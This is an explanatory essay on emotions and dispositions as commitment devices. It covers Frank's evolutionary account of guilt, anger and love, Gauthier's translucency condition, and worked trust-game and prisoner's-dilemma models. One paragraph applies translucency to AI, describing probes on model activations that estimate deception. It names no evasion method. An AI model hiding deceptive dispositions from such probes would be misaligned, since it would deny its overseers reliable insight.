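# Emotions and visible dispositions as commitment devices, from human faces to AI internals

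## What problem could a visible emotion or disposition solve?

A commitment problem arises when a person would gain by being bound to an act that will not be in their interest when the time comes. For example, a borrower whom no court can force to repay will struggle to find a lender, even if the loan would make both of them richer. Contracts, deposits and reputations are familiar remedies that work from outside the person. In the 1980s the economist Robert Frank and the philosopher David Gauthier each proposed a remedy that works from inside. Frank argued that natural selection favored felt emotions such as guilt and anger because they hold people to their promises and threats, and because other people can partly detect them. Gauthier argued that people benefit from having a disposition, or settled tendency, to keep agreements, provided that others can tell who has it with better than chance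 accuracy, even if not with certainty.

### The trust game

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, use a simplified version of the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. Two players, a trustor and a trustee, play it once. The trustor has 3 euros and either keeps them or hands them all to the trustee. If the trustor hands them over, the money doubles to 6 euros, and the trustee chooses whether to send back 0, 2, 4 or 6.

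| What the players do | Trustor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor keeps the money | 3 | 0 |
| Trustor hands it over, trustee returns 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Trustor hands it over, trustee returns 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Trustor hands it over, trustee returns 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Trustor hands it over, trustee returns 6 | 6 | 0 |

Game theorists can predict what selfish players will do by reasoning backward from the last move, a method called backward induction. A trustee who cares only about money and already holds the 6 euros does best by returning nothing. The trustor can foresee this, and so keeps the 3 euros rather than get 0. The trustor is left with 3 euros and the trustee with 0, when they could have had 4 and 2.

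A promise from the trustee does not help, because it does not change the payoffs in the table. But suppose something binds her to return 4 euros, and the trustor knows it. He then gets 4 euros if he hands over the money, instead of the 3 he would have by keeping it. So he hands it over, and she ends up with 2 euros instead of none.

Once the trustee has the 6 euros (*ex post*), returning 4 of them is therefore a pure loss, but before the trustor decides (*ex ante*), being someone who will return them is worth 2 euros. Akdeniz and van Veelen call such behavior "rationally irrational" because the act lowers the agent's payoff, or its reproductive fitness in the evolutionary version, while being committed to the act can raise it. The commitment helps only by influencing the other player's choice. If the trustor would have handed the money to anyone, being bound to return 4 euros would just have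 cost the trustee 4 euros.

Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that, even without a contract or a second meeting, she might prefer to send money back and feel bad if she didn't. If returning less than 4 euros makes her feel guilt equivalent to losing *g* euros, then returning nothing is worth 6 − *g* to her and returning 4 is worth 2. The guilt therefore leads her to return 4 only if *g* is greater than 4. If *g* were 3, she would enjoy the money less but still keep it.

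### Threats, and shares of a fixed sum

The same logic applies to people who want a bigger share. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, such as 4 euros in 1-euro coins, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A selfish responder accepts 1 euro rather than get nothing, and is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of zero. The proposer, again reasoning backward, therefore offers 1 euro or nothing.

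If the responder is instead known to reject any offer below 2 euros, the proposer's best move is an even split, because a lower offer would leave the proposer with nothing. Anger can serve the same purpose here as guilt did in the trust game, and it has less to overcome, because resentment at an offer of 1 euro only has to outweigh the loss of that euro.

But her commitment creates no wealth. The players have 4 euros to share with or without it, so her gain comes out of the proposer's share. If he misjudges her and offers 1 euro, she rejects the offer and both get nothing. Commitment therefore doesn't have to serve the common good, and Akdeniz and van Veelen add that even commitments that harm it can evolve. They see this as a strength of the theory as a description of people, because people are vengeful as well as honest.

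The two games also differ when players can choose their partners. A trustor choosing between two trustees will pick the one with a conscience, whereas a proposer choosing between two responders will pick the one who will accept a lower offer. A visible temper therefore helps mainly against people who cannot deal with someone else instead.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most research on the evolution of cooperation has used a different game, and Gauthier's argument concerns it too. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward *R*; if both defect, each gets the punishment *P*. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff *T* and the cooperator the sucker's payoff *S*. The order is

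*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, because *T* exceeds *R* and *P* exceeds *S*. But two defectors do worse than two cooperators, because *R* exceeds *P*. The trust game is close to a one-sided prisoner's dilemma in which only the trustee is tempted to defect and the trustor risks getting the sucker's payoff.

Temptation on both sides changes what kind of commitment is useful. If one player is known to be bound to cooperate unconditionally, the other can choose between *T* and *R*, and defects. A useful commitment has to depend on the partner, so that a player cooperates with those who will cooperate and defects against the rest. Each player therefore needs to be able to tell what the other is like before choosing.

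Two well-studied mechanisms can resolve the dilemma without commitment. If the same two people are likely to meet again, each can punish defection next time, and cooperation may become the selfish choice. If cooperators mostly interact with relatives, genes for cooperation can spread through the benefits to kin. Akdeniz and van Veelen do not deny either mechanism, but they doubt that these explain what is distinctive about humans. They point out that relatedness within hunter-gatherer groups is similar to that among chimpanzees or gorillas, and that human interactions are no more repeated. They propose instead that humans make a living by planning ahead and working together, and so face more situations in which one person moves first and depends on what another does later. This is a hypothesis about the human past, and the logic of commitment does not depend on it.

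### From bargaining tactics to feelings

The idea that giving up one's freedom can be an advantage entered game theory with the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), as del Corral notes in *Why do people keep their promises?*. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If he merely announces that he will go no higher, the seller, who knows what the house is worth to him, can wait for a better offer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who has seen the bet can take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

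Schelling points out that the seller can get around this device by offering the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. Nobody can pay to remove a person's anger in quite the same way, which is one advantage of a commitment that is internal to the person.

The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling's 1960 book, reissued as Schelling (1980). The book covers promises as well as threats. Corporations, for example, have a legal right to be sued, and without it no one would lend to them. In another example, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve wants to release his victim, and the victim would promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding. Schelling suggests that the victim might commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

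A person who threatens mutual harm has no incentive to carry out the threat, before or after the event, but does have an incentive to be bound to it, because a threat, unlike a promise, doesn't have to be carried out when it works. In the games above, the honest trustee pays out 4 euros in each successful deal, while the responder with a temper loses money only when someone fails to notice the temper.

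Schelling was writing about tactics and mentioned feelings in passing. He remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he is given $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Someone could also try to back a threat by pretending to crave revenge, but that option is "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful." These two remarks already contain most of the later theory, which combines a motive that really binds a person with a sign of it that others can see.

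In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (Hirshleifer 1984), a working paper published in 1987, Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, proposed that emotions can make threats and promises credible. In *The Affections and the Passions* (Hirshleifer 1993), he distinguished two kinds of emotion that can lead a selfish partner to cooperate: affections, which are stable goodwill or ill will toward a particular person, and passions, which are responses to what someone does, such as anger at an unfriendly act. He also argued that in any evolutionary version of the theory, emotional players must gain materially, not only feel good, to survive competition with selfish players.

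In the trust game, the condition rules out simple affection. Suppose the trustee is fond of the trustor and values each euro he has at a fixed amount of her own money. Each euro she returns leaves her with one less and him with one more. If she values his euro at 90 cents, she returns nothing, so her affection doesn't bind her. If she values it at 1.10 euros, she returns all 6 and ends with zero, as if no one had trusted her. Guilt at returning less than a fair amount works better, because it stops once she has returned 4 euros.

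### Binding, and being detected

An internal commitment works only if it binds people to act against their immediate interest when the moment comes and others can detect it beforehand. Schelling made the same point about bargaining tactics, which he thought depended on both incurring a commitment and communicating it persuasively. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, extend the point to emotions, arguing that if anger commits a person to following through on a threat, the person must also display the anger for it to influence anyone. A trustee with strong but invisible guilt would return the 4 euros, but the trustor has no reason to trust her in the first place.

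Feelings are not obviously good at either job. In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, Fessler and Quintelier distinguish subjective commitment, where the penalty for backing out is internal and mostly emotional, from objective commitment, where a person's earlier action has created an external penalty. Resolving to save for old age is a subjective commitment, while putting the savings in an account with heavy penalties for early withdrawal is an objective one. They argue that signals of objective commitment are more reliable, which seems right as far as it goes, since anyone can inspect the terms of an account.

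They also object to calling an emotion a commitment device. They define a device as an action someone takes to make a commitment hold, and argue that applying the term to emotions splits the person into a strategist and a separate creature with feelings. This is a fair objection to the wording, but it doesn't undermine the evolutionary claim, which needs no strategist. People who felt guilt may have done better than people who did not, without anyone having chosen to feel it.

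Detection is the harder condition to meet. Akdeniz and van Veelen concede that once committed individuals are established, a mutant that only seems committed could do better than them. They set this problem aside and argue that because people reject unfair offers and return money entrusted to them, evolution must have found some way to make commitment work. But this behavior is mainly evidence of binding, since a person can feel bound to return money without strangers being able to tell in advance. How well people read one another is a separate empirical question.

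An agent is transparent if others can identify its disposition with certainty, opaque if they cannot identify it at all, and translucent if they can identify it better than chance but sometimes get it wrong.

In the trust game, a trustor who thinks the trustee is bound with probability *q* expects 4*q* euros from handing over the money and 3 from keeping it, so he trusts her if *q* is above three quarters. If trustees are opaque, he has to treat them all alike, so a trustee never gains by being bound. If he trusts none of them, they all get nothing, and if he trusts all of them, the selfish ones keep 6 euros while the bound ones keep 2. If trustees are transparent, he trusts only the bound ones, who get 2 euros while the selfish ones get nothing.

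Translucency falls in between, and the outcome depends on the error rates. Suppose that half of all trustees are bound, and that some marker (an observable sign correlated with a disposition, such as a blush) appears in 80 percent of the bound and 20 percent of the selfish. Four in five trustees who show the marker are then bound, so the trustor expects 3.2 euros from trusting one of them and does so. Bound trustees average 1.6 euros and selfish ones 1.2. If the rates are 70 and 30 percent instead, the trustor expects only 2.8 euros, so he keeps his money and every trustee gets zero. Being readable better than chance may therefore not be enough. How much better it has to be depends on the payoffs, and Gauthier's condition gives the threshold for the prisoner's dilemma.

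The question arises for AI because a developer can look inside a model in a way that no trustor can look inside a human trustee. As a neural network processes text, it produces numbers called activations, which make up its internal state. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates a property, such as deception, from these activations. Probes make mistakes, so a model examined this way is translucent at best, and only to people with access to its internals.

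## How does Frank argue that selection favored felt emotions?

In *Страсти в нашем разуме*, the third Russian edition of his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*, Frank (2024) credits Schelling, Hirshleifer, Gauthier and others with the idea that an irrational inclination can benefit the person who has it. But he writes that none of them had worked on whether or how other people can notice such inclinations, and he thought he could add something there. He had built a formal model around the same point a year before the book, in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987), which observes that a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but that being a known blusher is a great advantage in situations requiring trust.

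Frank argues that an emotion changes what a person wants at the moment of temptation and has outward signs that are hard to control. Other people can therefore choose their partners, and their victims, partly by those signs. People who have the emotion get into more deals and suffer fewer attacks than people who lack it. If these gains outweigh the emotion's disadvantages, selection favors it.

### A tax on the selfish choice

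Frank compares guilt and anger to hunger. A person with low blood sugar feels hungry and eats, without calculating whether eating serves any goal. A dieter can refuse the food but has to put up with the hunger, just as someone who lets an injury pass has to put up with the resentment. People can still choose the selfish option, but these feelings make it less attractive.

This is a weaker commitment than Schelling's enforceable bets, but it has the advantage that argument doesn't easily remove it. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books gives the example of a shopper who refuses to buy South African fruit under apartheid. The shopper still doesn't want the fruit even though it is cheaper and someone has made an apparently convincing case that a boycott won't help. If people could reason themselves out of guilt by noticing that nobody will find out, guilt wouldn't protect a partner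 in exactly the cases where the partner needs it.

### Guilt, anger, envy and love

Guilt addresses the trustee's problem from the trust game. Frank asks readers to imagine losing an envelope at a crowded concert, with $1,000 in cash inside and their name on the front. He then asks whether they know anyone outside their family who would be sure to return it. Most people say they do. They also think they know more people who would return $100 than $1,000, and that someone who would return $1,000 without hesitation might keep $50,000. These answers are what one would expect if guilt can outweigh only a limited gain.

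Anger can make a threat believable. In Frank's example, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. If Jones prosecutes, he will get the briefcase back and Smith will spend 60 days in jail, but Jones will lose $300 in earnings by spending the day in court. Prosecuting would therefore leave him $100 worse off than letting the matter go. Jones is also about to move to a distant city, so he has no reason to build a reputation for toughness. If Smith knows that Jones is selfish and calculating, he can safely take the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to give up more than $100 to see him punished, he won't steal it, and Jones will never have to go to court.

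Envy, which Frank links closely to a sense of fairness, helps people bargain. *Explaining Tastes*, a teaching guide to a chapter of Frank's economics textbook, gives a worked example. Abdul and Benjamin each have 10 units of wealth and can earn another 10 between them by doing a project together. Each cares about his position relative to the other, and his satisfaction equals his own wealth squared, divided by the other's wealth. Without the project, each has a satisfaction of 10. If Abdul receives a share *P* of the profit, his satisfaction is (10 + *P*)² / (20 − *P*), which is higher than 10 only if *P* is above 3.03. A selfish Abdul would take any positive share, but an envious one refuses anything below 3.03 and means it. The project still goes ahead because the profit is large enough to give both men more than 3.03. If envy made each of them insist on more than half, they would lose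 the whole 10.

Love helps partners trust each other to stay. Two people who set up a household give up other chances, and either might later meet someone more suitable. If each stays only while a calculation favors it, neither can safely invest much in the relationship. A person who loves the other would suffer emotionally from leaving, even for a better match. Frank claims that in personal relationships, people who act from love and attachment often do better than selfish people, even in purely material terms. In Hirshleifer's terms, love is an affection because it attaches to one person, while anger is a passion.

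### How the feeling shows

Frank says people read feelings from posture, breathing rate, the pitch and timbre of the voice, sweating, facial muscle tone and eye movement. He gives an example from a political rally in Berkeley, where a large Irish setter wandered through an excited crowd, picked out a young man sitting on some steps in a drugged stupor, walked around him and urinated on his back. The young man did not move. Getting angry at that point would have gained him nothing, since his shirt was already wet and the dog might have bitten him. In Frank's view, his problem was that the dog could tell beforehand from his blank face that he was a safe target, while looking normal was enough to protect everyone else.

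The story shows that even a dog can read a passing state. But the argument depends on people reading something more lasting, which is how a partner will feel when a chance to cheat comes up next month. This matters especially for guilt, because an honest person making a deal has nothing to feel guilty about yet, so there may be no guilt to see.

Frank's best candidate for a visible sign of honesty is probably sympathy, which a person can feel and show while making the deal. The Washington Examiner's *Good Works* quotes him on a facial expression that people in every culture recognize as sadness, distress, sympathy or something similar. He says most people cannot produce it on command, but their facial muscles form it automatically when they have the feeling. A partner can learn a person's motive from such a sign, but still has to infer the person's behavior from that motive.

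Frank thinks people already make such inferences, and he uses the lost envelope again to show it. Readers who are sure that a friend would return the money can't have learned this from the friend's record, because nobody would know if the friend had kept someone's envelope before. They are confident because they think they know how bad the friend would feel. Frank claims only that this shows most people accept the main premise of his theory, and he grants that plenty of people who seemed trustworthy have let their friends down. The judgments don't have to be certain for his argument to work, just as a weather forecast doesn't have to be certain to help someone plan a picnic.

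Even if feelings show, an opportunist might hope to keep the feelings and cheat only on rare, safe occasions. Frank's example is skipping the tip at a restaurant in a distant city. A generous tip at a regular restaurant brings good service next time, which he calls prudence rather than honesty, but a tip away from home brings no such benefit. Frank would leave it anyway because character takes practice. A diner who skips the tip weakens the feelings that make him honest elsewhere, and other people may notice that change in his feelings rather than the missing tip.

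This is the weakest part of the argument. Frank supports it mainly by saying that nobody has successfully challenged the nineteenth-century view that traits of character need training and practice. He applies this view to himself, saying that he is now less resentful about paying his taxes because he sees them as an investment in his own honesty. He admits that he doesn't know for sure whether the investment is worthwhile.

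### Why the population settles at 75 percent

Suppose, then, that cooperators look different from defectors to anyone who makes the effort to check. To work out how many of each there will be, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. Let *h* be the share of cooperators in the population, and assume that the type with the higher average payoff becomes more common.

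If checking is impossible, everyone meets partners at random. Cooperators then average 4*h*, and defectors average 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + 4*h*. Defectors are always 2 ahead, so cooperators die out. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank compares free and reliable checking to a world in which every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Cooperators then deal only with one another and earn 4, while defectors have only one another and earn 2, so defectors die out.

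Now suppose that checking a partner lowers a cooperator's payoff by 1. A cooperator who checks is sure of a cooperative partner and nets 3, while one who trusts blindly averages 4*h*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when 4*h* is less than 3, that is, when cooperators make up less than 75 percent of the population.

| Share of cooperators | What cooperators do | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
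|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Scrutinize | 3 | 2 |
| Just under 75% | Scrutinize | 3 | 2 |
| Just over 75% | Trust blindly | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | Trust blindly | 3.6 | 5.6 |

When cooperators make up less than 75 percent of the population, they earn more than defectors and their share grows. Above 75 percent, defectors are scarce enough that cooperators stop checking their partners. Defectors can then find victims, and the cooperators' share shrinks. The population therefore moves toward 75 percent cooperators from either side, and neither type dies out.

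*Explaining Tastes* works through the same model with payoffs of 6, 4, 8 and 0 instead of 4, 2, 6 and 0, which puts the balance point at five sixths. According to the guide, students usually follow the reasoning until cooperators stop gathering information, but miss why the population then falls back on its own.

In the table, all cooperators change their behavior at once, and the two types never earn the same. But if some cooperators can check while others don't, the population can stay at exactly 75 percent cooperators. Suppose half the population are cooperators who check, a quarter are cooperators who trust blindly, and a quarter are defectors. People meet at random, and those who check turn away defectors and pair with another cooperator instead. Checkers earn 4, minus 1 for checking. Blind trusters meet a defector a quarter of the time, so they earn three quarters of 4. Defectors find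 a blind truster a quarter of the time and otherwise end up with another defector, so they earn a quarter of 6 plus three quarters of 2. All three types earn 3, which is 1 more than they would earn if everyone defected and 1 less than if everyone were honest and nobody needed to check.

With a scrutiny cost of *c*, cooperators stop checking when 4*h* exceeds 4 − *c*, so the population settles at a cooperator share of 1 − *c*/4. A cost of 0.4 gives 90 percent cooperators, and a cost of 1.5 gives 62.5 percent. Frank likewise concludes that the more it costs to detect character, the more defectors a society will have. If the cost is above 2, cooperators who check earn less than defectors earn from each other, and cooperators disappear. *Explaining Tastes* has a variant that raises the defectors' payoff instead. Cooperators who check earn 5 in the guide's version, so if two defectors each got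 5.5 from dealing with one another, defectors would do better than cooperators at every population share.

The model favors cooperators by assuming that looking for an honest partner lowers their payoff by the same amount however rare honest people are. In fact, a cooperator would have to examine more candidates when fewer were honest. Suppose that each examination lowers her payoff by 0.5. If a share *h* of the population is honest, she has to examine 1/*h* candidates on average, so her net payoff is 4 − 0.5/*h*. This is more than the defectors' 2 only if *h* is above 25 percent. Above that level cooperators grow to about 85 percent of the population, and below it they die out. This version of the model can explain how honesty persists once it is common, but not how it became common.

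### When the marker is noisy

In the simple model, scrutinizing someone reveals for certain whether they are honest. Real faces don't allow that certainty, so Frank's 1987 paper also treats the marker as continuous. Each person has an observable feature that is partly heritable, and the heritable part differs between honest and dishonest people. The feature has a different distribution in each group, but the two distributions overlap.

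Call the marker's value *s*, and let *f*<sub>H</sub>(*s*) and *f*<sub>D</sub>(*s*) be how common that value is among honest and dishonest people. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives the chance that a person with marker *s* is honest:

P(honest | *s*) = *h* *f*<sub>H</sub>(*s*) / [*h* *f*<sub>H</sub>(*s*) + (1 − *h*) *f*<sub>D</sub>(*s*)].

A cooperator who deals with this person expects 4 times that probability. If she can earn 2 by working alone, she should deal with anyone whose chance of being honest is above one half. That gives a cutoff. She deals if

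*f*<sub>H</sub>(*s*) / *f*<sub>D</sub>(*s*) > (1 − *h*) / *h*,

which means that the marker has to favor honesty by more than the population favors dishonesty.

Suppose honest people average 60 on the marker and dishonest people average 40, with scores in each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If half the population is honest, someone who scores 55 has a 73 percent chance of being honest, and a cooperator should deal with them. If only a tenth is honest, the same score means a 23 percent chance, and she should not. The cutoff is 50 in the first population and 61 in the second. The value of a given face to its owner therefore depends on how many other people are honest.

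Where such a population settles also depends on who pairs with whom. Everyone prefers a partner with a high score, so suppose people with similar scores pair up. Those below the cutoff work either alone or with a defector, and their payoff is 2 in both cases.

| Share of cooperators | Cutoff score | Cooperators average | Defectors average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 3.23 | 2.45 |
| 75% | 44.5 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
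| 90% | 39 | 3.78 | 3.70 |
| 95% | 35.3 | 3.87 | 4.23 |

Cooperators and defectors do equally well when about 91 percent of people are honest. Reading the marker takes no effort in this version, but defectors still survive because some of them happen to look honest and because cooperators accept less honest-looking partners as honesty becomes more common. When half the population is honest, 16 percent of cooperators never get a deal because they happen to look too dishonest.

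The shape of the distributions also matters when cooperators are rare. The yes-or-no marker from the trust game appeared in 80 percent of honest people and 20 percent of cheats, so seeing it multiplies the odds that someone is honest by at most four. If fewer than a fifth of people are honest, someone who shows the marker is still more likely to be a cheat. Nobody deals, so everybody earns 2 and honesty brings no advantage. With the bell curves, a few cooperators score so high that almost no defectors match them, so they can still find each other. But if 1 percent of the population is honest, the cutoff is 73 and nine in ten cooperators score below it.

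These calculations assume that a defector's score always comes from the defectors' curve. A defector who could get a score from the honest people's curve would do better than everyone else, and critics have raised this objection forcefully.

### How the feelings could have started

Frank has to explain why the first people with a conscience did well, when they had hardly anyone to cooperate with and nobody had learned to read the outward signs of one. He argues that moral emotions began as a way of controlling impulses, and that other people came to read their signs only later.

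Frank starts from the observation that people give too much weight to immediate gains and losses. Suppose that two players of the game above will meet four times, and that if one cheats, the other will defect from then on. Cheating at the first meeting brings 6 instead of 4, a gain of 2, but then 2 instead of 4 at each of the other three meetings, a loss of 6. Even a selfish player loses overall by cheating. But a player who feels future losses at only a quarter of their size counts the 6 as 1.5, and cheats. A pang of guilt worth 1, felt now, would cut the gain from cheating to 1 and stop him. Guilt here makes up for his shortsightedness, and it benefits him even if nobody can see it and nobody else has it.

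The second stage begins once such emotions are widespread. Feeling them has side effects on the face, voice and body that at first serve no purpose in communication. Observers gradually learn to associate these effects with the feeling, and therefore with how the person will behave. The emotion then brings a further benefit, because people will make one-off deals with someone who shows it. Selection can then refine the signs for communication.

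The order of events avoids the problem of rare cooperators, since impulse control could make the feelings common before anyone relied on them as a signal. But the two jobs require different amounts of guilt. In the example, anything above 0.5 is enough to keep a shortsighted player honest with someone he will meet again. In a single meeting with a cooperator, cheating brings an extra 2 and no later penalty, so guilt must exceed 2. A conscience that evolved only to correct impatience could be too weak for dealings with strangers. If so, the second stage would have had to strengthen it as well as make it visible.

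Collins (2012), reviewing the book in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, suggests why evolution may have added an emotion to restrain impatience instead of making people more patient. Evolution works from what is already there, and impatience may have been useful for a long time before people had many chances for repeated trade. It may still have been useful for other purposes afterward, so restraining it in some situations may have been easier than removing it. Collins offers this as an illustration and says that it might not be true.

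He is less convinced by the second stage. Faking an emotion seems fairly easy to him, and many psychopaths look trustworthy. If cheats are still uncommon, that may be because people eventually find them out and stop dealing with them, in which case reputation limits cheating more than faces do. He adds that people adjust their honesty to the chance of getting caught, and that those with higher IQs are more trustworthy, though he doubts they are more emotional. All this suggests that calculation explains a good deal of honest behavior, though not the tip in the distant city, where there is no reputation to protect.

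Frank thinks there is convincing evidence that some of the emotions are inborn, but says that they would work just as well if people acquired them entirely from culture. His theory requires only that people who have the feelings look different, on average, from people who don't.

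## What does Gauthier's translucency condition require?

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) asks whether people who care only about their own interests have reason to keep agreements as well as to make them. He means his argument to hold even for someone without a conscience, though he expects societies to bring up their members to feel guilty when they cheat. In a passage that MacIntosh (1989) quotes in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier explains that he leaves feelings out because it would be too easy to show that cheating is against a person's interests if that person already felt bad about it.

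### Two kinds of maximizer

Gauthier argues against the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him more. Gauthier calls this type of person a straightforward maximizer, someone who always does what best serves his own interest at that moment. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a straightforward maximizer defects.

A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements with people she takes to be similarly disposed. Gauthier gives the example of a hunt in which each hunter has a particular task. He calls such a plan a joint strategy because it covers what everyone does. A constrained maximizer will do her part, even if she could gain by leaving her post, on two conditions. The plan must be nearly fair and nearly optimal if everyone follows it, and she must expect to do better than if everyone acted separately. If she thinks the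 others are straightforward maximizers, the second condition isn't met and she acts as they do.

Constrained maximization is different from cooperating for the sake of future business. If two people know they will meet exactly ten times, a straightforward maximizer may have reasons to cooperate early on, but he will defect at the tenth meeting. A constrained maximizer will still cooperate then if she thinks her partner is constrained too. Gauthier insists that her disposition "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise." His calculation compares how well people with each disposition can expect to do, which leaves open whether it is rational for her to act on hers at the tenth meeting.

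### Opaque and transparent players

Gauthier assigns payoffs from 0 to 1 to the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma. A player gets 0 for cooperating with a defector, *u′* if both defect, *u″* if both cooperate, and 1 for defecting on a cooperator. Setting the worst payoff at 0 and the best at 1 is a choice of scale, but the sizes of *u′* and *u″* matter. The the share of constrained maximizers in the population is *r*.

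If people are opaque, constrained maximizers have to treat everyone alike. If they cooperate with everyone, they average *ru″*, while straightforward maximizers average *r* + (1 − *r*)*u′*, which is always more. If they cooperate with no one, both types get *u′*, so constrained maximizers never do better than straightforward ones.

As Gauthier presents the argument, the Foole grants constrained maximizers more than this. He assumes they know when others are going to cooperate, so they get *u″* from cooperators and *u′* from everyone else. But a straightforward maximizer with the same knowledge would get 1 from the cooperators instead of *u″*, and so would still do better.

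Gauthier answers that this treats other people's cooperation as fixed, when it may depend on what they think of the person they are dealing with. If people are transparent, constrained maximizers refuse to cooperate with straightforward ones, who then always get *u′*. A constrained maximizer averages *ru″* + (1 − *r*)*u′*, which is *r*(*u″* − *u′*) more. This difference is positive as long as there are other constrained maximizers. Straightforward maximizers would sign the same agreements, but Gauthier says "they would not be admitted as parties to agreement" because others know they would break the agreements.

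### Deriving the condition

Gauthier recognizes that nobody is completely transparent, so he assumes that people are translucent. The main reason to believe this is that people often predict correctly what others will do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes. It adds that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public. Capraro and Halpern (2016) mention physical clues to deception, such as wider pupils, and the "tells" that professional poker players look for. These observations make some degree of translucency plausible, but Gauthier's argument needs a particular degree.

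Gauthier derives the condition using two probabilities, and Esmaeili (2021) reproduces the derivation in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she fails to recognize him but he recognizes her and exploits her. In all other cases both players get *u′*.

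A constrained maximizer therefore starts from *u′*. With probability *rp* she meets another constrained maximizer and they cooperate, which raises her payoff by *u″* − *u′*. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* she meets a straightforward maximizer who exploits her, and she loses *u′*. Her expected payoff is

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from *u′*. With probability *rq* he meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her, which gains him 1 − *u′*. His expected payoff is

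*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

Constraint pays if the first expression is larger than the second. Subtracting *u′* from both and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the losses of constrained maximizers who trust the wrong person, and it approaches zero as straightforward maximizers become rare. The first term does not shrink, because someone considering whether to become a straightforward maximizer would still find plenty of victims in an honest population.

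In an earlier essay, *Reason and Maximization*, Gauthier argued that constraint pays because a constrained maximizer has some chance of cooperating and a straightforward maximizer has none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that some chance is not enough, because the gains from cooperation must outweigh the losses from occasional exploitation. Gauthier's 1986 condition includes those losses.

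### How accurately people have to read each other

Take *u′* = 1/3 and *u″* = 2/3. These are the payoffs from Frank's model (0, 2, 4 and 6) divided by 6. The first term of the condition is then 2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*, so constraint pays if

*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*.

Gauthier doesn't say how well people must read each other to reach this ratio. As an illustration that isn't part of his argument, suppose each person reads the other correctly with probability *a*, independently of whether the other reads them correctly. Two constrained maximizers then recognize each other with probability *a*². A straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one if he reads her correctly and she misreads him, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *a*). So *p*/*q* = *a*/(1 − *a*).

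| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Accuracy (*a*) must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 67.9% |

As *r* approaches 1, the required accuracy falls toward two thirds. People who read each other correctly 60 percent of the time would be translucent, but with these payoffs constrained maximizers would do worse than straightforward ones in any population. If half the population is constrained and accuracy is 80 percent, constrained maximizers average 0.413 and straightforward ones 0.387. At 70 percent, straightforward maximizers do better, averaging 0.403 to the constrained maximizers' 0.380.

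The derivation simplifies the game in two ways. It assumes that a straightforward maximizer has to recognize his victim before exploiting her, although in a one-off prisoner's dilemma he defects on everyone. It also leaves out a case that Gauthier deliberately ignores, in which one constrained maximizer misreads another and may defect on a partner who cooperates. If constrained maximizers instead cooperate with everyone who looks constrained to them, correcting the first simplification helps straightforward maximizers and correcting the second helps constrained maximizers. With these payoffs the two corrections cancel out, so the accuracy thresholds in the table stay the same.

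Other payoffs give very different thresholds. When half the population is constrained, the right-hand side of Gauthier's condition simplifies to 1/(*u″* − *u′*). If cooperation raises the payoff from 0.1 to 0.9, *p*/*q* has to exceed only 1.25, and an accuracy of 56 percent is enough. If cooperation raises it from 0.45 to 0.55, the ratio has to exceed 10 and accuracy has to be above 91 percent. So the same two people might be able to read each other well enough for a deal with large gains for both, but not for one with small gains.

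How translucent people must be also depends on what exactly others can see. *Translucent Players* (2014), an earlier version of Capraro and Halpern's paper, considers a player who thinks that if he switches to another strategy, the other player may notice and respond. Suppose his partner plans to cooperate, but will notice a switch to defection with probability *α* and then defect as well. With Gauthier's payoffs, defecting brings him 1 if she misses the switch and 1/3 if she notices it, while cooperating brings him 2/3. He does better by cooperating if *α* is above one half. This threshold is lower than two thirds because the partner never mistakes an honest player for a cheat. Even a straightforward maximizer would cooperate if he believed that a decision to cheat was likely enough to show on his face.

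### When constrained maximizers are rare

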